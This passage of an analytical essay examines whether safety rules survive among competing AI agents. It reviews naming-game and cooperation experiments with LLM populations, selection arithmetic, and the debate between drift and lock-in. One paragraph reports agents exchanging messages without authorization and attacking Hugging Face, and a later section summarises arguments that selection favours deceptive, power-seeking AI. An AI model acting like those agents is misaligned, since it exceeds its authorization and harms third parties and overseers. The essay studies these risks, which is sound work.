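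Publishing a framework, by contrast, was voluntary and is now a legal duty, so a company that stopped would risk fines as well as criticism. This change could still be reversed, because a federal law could replace two working state laws with something weaker, though it could also strengthen the duty. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that leaked in the autumn of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing because of how much state law it would have overridden.

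Companies have mostly met the requirements that were manageable for them. Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards in 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, after narrowing the security standard. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern from a shallow agreement. Outside audits have not yet been tested. The first real test will come when an auditor objects to a model that a company is about to release while a rival is already selling a similar one.

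## Whether rules can hold among competing AI agents

Competing AI agents can lose a rule without anyone deciding to drop it, if people make more copies of the agents that ignore it than of those that follow it. An AI company, by contrast, has to decide to drop a safety rule, and it often has to publish the change.

### What changes when agents carry the rules

Treaties and company policies depend on officials and managers, who usually stay in their jobs for years and train their successors. An AI agent's behavior comes from a trained model and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions written by a developer or customer. Anyone with access to the model can start thousands of identical agents, which will all share any well-trained rule and any flaw. Their behavior can also change quickly, because developers replace their leading models within months and a customer can rewrite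 a prompt in minutes.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) point out that groups of LLM agents meet the three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Agents vary because they run on different models and prompts. They pass on their behaviour, either from earlier models to later ones or directly between agents. Users and developers favour the agents that do their tasks best. If following a rule makes an agent slower or less profitable, this selection works against the rule even if nobody objects to it.

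Agents can also influence one another while they work. In July 2026, according to METR (2026) and Redwood Research, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorization, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were part of an OpenAI experiment and were not working for customers, but the episode is evidence that conduct can spread among agents against their developer's intentions.

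### Conventions in groups of language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; journal version 2025) tested whether language models can settle on a convention by themselves. It adapted the naming game that Centola and colleagues had played with people. Software paired agents at random within a group of 24, and each agent picked a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

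Groups agreed on a single letter with every model. They took about 15 rounds, except with Llama 2, the oldest model, which was slower. Groups of 200 agents running on Llama 3 also reached agreement.

The letters were interchangeable, but the groups still favoured some over others. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they picked each about half the time on their first turn, yet all 40 groups ended up with M. The cause was how agents responded to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. A developer who tested single agents with no history would have found no preference.

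The researchers then started groups in complete agreement on one letter and introduced agents that always used the other. The table gives the smallest number of these committed agents that overturned the convention.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
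| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Claude's figure is close to the 25 per cent that Centola and colleagues found for people, but the figures vary so widely between language models that they evidently have no common tipping point. Every member of the Llama 3.1 groups started out using Q, yet the groups abandoned it without any committed agents, so even unanimous compliance can be unstable. The comparison between models is rough because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters in this test, and the researchers ran it three times instead of ten.

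### Larger groups and networks

Because running thousands of language models at once is expensive, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to study large groups. The simulations were based on how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history. Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always agreed on the same word, but that size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, individual Llama agents favored one word and groups of six or more favored the other, so a test of five agents would have predicted the wrong result for a hundred.

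In these simulations any agent could meet any other, but most real agents will deal with a limited set of partners. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. When a few agents had many more connections than the rest, the median minority needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if its members held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they held the least-connected positions. An agent that buys for a large online marketplace might therefore matter far more to a rule's survival than thousands of personal assistants.

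Networks also changed how large a randomly placed minority had to be to overturn the favoured word. For Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the median share needed fell from 29 per cent when any two agents could meet to 13 per cent when each agent had four fixed partners. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 24 to 31 per cent. Most of the models needed a smaller minority on a network, so experiments in which all agents mix can overstate how stable conventions are.

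### Conformity without rewards

Agents may follow a majority even when nobody pays them to. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents a list of everyone else's opinions and asked each to support one of two positions. They tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In nearly all cases, the chance that an agent chose the first position was close to

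*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The group's balance of opinion, *m*, is −1 if everyone supports the second position and 1 if everyone supports the first. The strength of conformity is *β*, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards the first position.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first position about 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group supports the second position (*m* = −0.9), the figure falls to about 4 per cent, which is less than the 5 per cent who already support the first, so the majority persists. If *h* is 0.5, an agent facing the same majority chooses the first position about 17 per cent of the time, and the group gradually returns to the position its members prefer.

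Groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with the Gemini model tested and 30 per cent with the ChatGPT one. In one trial, 35 agents with fixed opinions joined a group of 50 and later left, but the group kept the opinion they had brought. On a different question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

Conformity could therefore protect a harmful practice as well as a useful rule from agents inclined to break it, much as social pressure kept the players in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment choosing blue. Because agents respond to the majority they see, someone could also influence them by faking one. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models follow the majority more closely, which would strengthen both effects.

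### Cooperation when cheating pays

A rule of restraint, unlike a convention in the naming game, gives each agent a reason to cheat. Vallinder and Hughes studied a game with that incentive. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and took turns as donor and recipient for 12 rounds. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up, so everyone did well if everyone gave, but each agent did better by keeping its own units and accepting others' gifts. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see how generous the recipient had been in its last turn as donor.

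After each game the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. The researchers ran this for ten generations, five times with each model. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those on OpenAI's GPT-4o became less so, and those on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. This looks like a tipping point, although five runs are too few to locate one.

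Letting agents punish one another had mixed effects. Donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. With this option, Claude groups tended to become richer, though their agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. A penalty that agents can impose on one another may therefore destroy more resources than it protects.

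Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of Claude's improvement came from selection, since its new agents may have tended to write more generous strategies anyway. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different prompts, received an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. An agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token of output cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt.

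Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the second, which charged by the token. It rose to 67 per cent in a control version that removed agents at random, so the rewording did not cause the fall. The model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, but charging by the token favoured prompts with lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Nobody had told the agents how the market worked, and they received no feedback, so they could not have planned this.

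Pressure to cut costs could also remove rules that require an agent to check its work or ask a person's permission, because following them takes tokens and time. The danger is greatest where the customer doesn't notice the violation or where it harms somebody else, because a customer who kept getting wrong sums would soon complain.

### What the games leave out

Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model, while agents on the open internet will run on many. Several of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. The agents had no owners who could rewrite their instructions after poor results, and they could not sue, sign contracts or refuse to deal with a stranger. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent assessments that found language models inconsistent and biased in social simulations. That is a serious problem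 for anyone using the models to stand in for people, but it matters less here because the subject is how the models themselves behave.

Agents that settle on the same letter have only formed a shared habit, so the experiments are better evidence of how behaviour spreads among agents than of whether agents would defend a rule.

### How a small disadvantage adds up

Simple arithmetic shows how selection could wear down a rule. Suppose 99 per cent of agents follow a rule, but each leaves only 95 copies for every 100 that a rule-breaking agent leaves. If *p* is the share that follows the rule after *t* rounds of copying, then

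*p* / (1 − *p*) = (0.99 / 0.01) × 0.95^*t*.

After 100 rounds the right-hand side is about 0.59, so the share of agents following the rule has fallen to about 37 per cent. After 50 rounds the share is still 88 per cent, and an observer at that point might conclude that the rule was holding up well.

A penalty can reverse the trend if it is larger than the rule-breakers' 5 per cent advantage. If it cuts their copying by 8 per cent, the ratio of rule-followers to rule-breakers is multiplied by 0.95/0.92 each round, and a rule-following share that had fallen to 37 per cent recovers to about 94 per cent in another 100 rounds. When only some rule-breakers are caught, the chance of being caught times the loss has to exceed 5 per cent. If one in ten is caught each round, those caught must lose more than half of their copies.

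The speed depends on how long a round lasts. If customers choose between prompts every week, 100 rounds take just under two years. If each round is a new generation of models and there are four a year, 100 rounds take 25 years. The result also requires some rule-breakers to select. If every agent followed the rule and copying were perfect, the share of agents following it would stay at 100 per cent, however large the advantage of breaking it.

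### The argument that rules will drift

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known argument for drift in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He expects competing companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and to prefer systems that get results with few restrictions. He argues that repeated rounds of this selection would favour systems that deceive people and seek power, even if most developers wanted something better. He thinks careful design and institutions that reward cooperation could counteract this pressure.

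In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) object that people have so far decided which AI systems to reproduce, as breeders do with domestic animals. Breeders can select for obedience, so evolution need not produce selfishness. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could gravely endanger society if they reproduced without human supervision.

In an April 2026 paper, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry called these cases "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, classes the cutting-edge methods they describe as breeder scenarios, since people set the benchmarks and control reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that breeders can still go wrong. Breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Breeders may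 also have to give up some usefulness to keep a system controllable.

Pilgrim and colleagues' market supports this reply, because people wrote its rules and still bred agents that gave useless answers. It also supports Boudry's side to some extent, because agents became accurate when the market penalized mistakes. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to measure when a deployed system has become able to evolve. Without such a measure, it is hard to tell when a population of bred agents has become an ecosystem.

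### The argument that early rules could last

Other scholars expect advanced AI to make some early values last a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that an institution built on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can) could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. It would have to preserve a detailed record of its goals, pursue them competently and prevent anyone from disrupting it. Past regimes lost their values through foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their leaders, social and technological change, and internal rebellion. AI officials would not age, and the institution could compare new ones with stored copies of earlier ones.

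Error correction is important to this argument. Suppose each round of copying has a 2 per cent chance of corrupting a rule. A single chain of copies then has only a 13 per cent chance of preserving the rule for 100 rounds. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority version to correct any odd one out after every round, the rule is lost only when at least two copies are corrupted in the same round, which has about a 0.12 per cent chance of happening each time. The chance of preserving the rule for 100 rounds rises to about 89 per cent, and more copies would raise it further.

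The philosopher William MacAskill also discusses lock-in in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* and compares values at such a time to molten glass, which can take many shapes before it sets. He regards lock-in mainly as a danger, because people in most past centuries would have preserved values we now reject, including the acceptance of slavery. He wants humanity to keep its options open, so he would not welcome every early rule that lasted.

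### What separates the two arguments

The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about the world in which agents operate.

| Assumption | If rules drift | If rules lock in |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Violators lose less than they gain | Overseers find violators and stop them |
| Copying | New agents differ from old ones | New agents inherit the same values exactly |
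| Power | Many rivals, none able to restrain the rest | One dominant institution, or several that agree |

Conditions in late 2026 are closer to those that lead to drift. Several companies compete, and few rules for agents carry a reliable penalty for breaking them. Developers can copy a finished model exactly, but they usually replace it with a newly trained one, which has to learn the rule again. Keeping an exact copy of the rule's text doesn't solve this because, as Lindsey acknowledged, alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations.

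Concentrated power would change the outlook most. *What is lock-in?* reports that Jess Riedel defines lock-in in terms of a single decision-maker at the highest level whose values don't change. Such a decision-maker could enforce a rule on every agent, and no competitor could gain by breaking it. But it could also abandon the rule, with no rival or regulator able to object. If agents compete for years before one institution becomes dominant, that institution might preserve whatever rules survived the competition, which could be much weaker than the ones people first agreed on.

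Enforcement does not have to come from a single authority. In the worked example, rule-breaking agents would no longer have an advantage if so many banks and shops turned them away that they lost more than 5 per cent of their copies each round.
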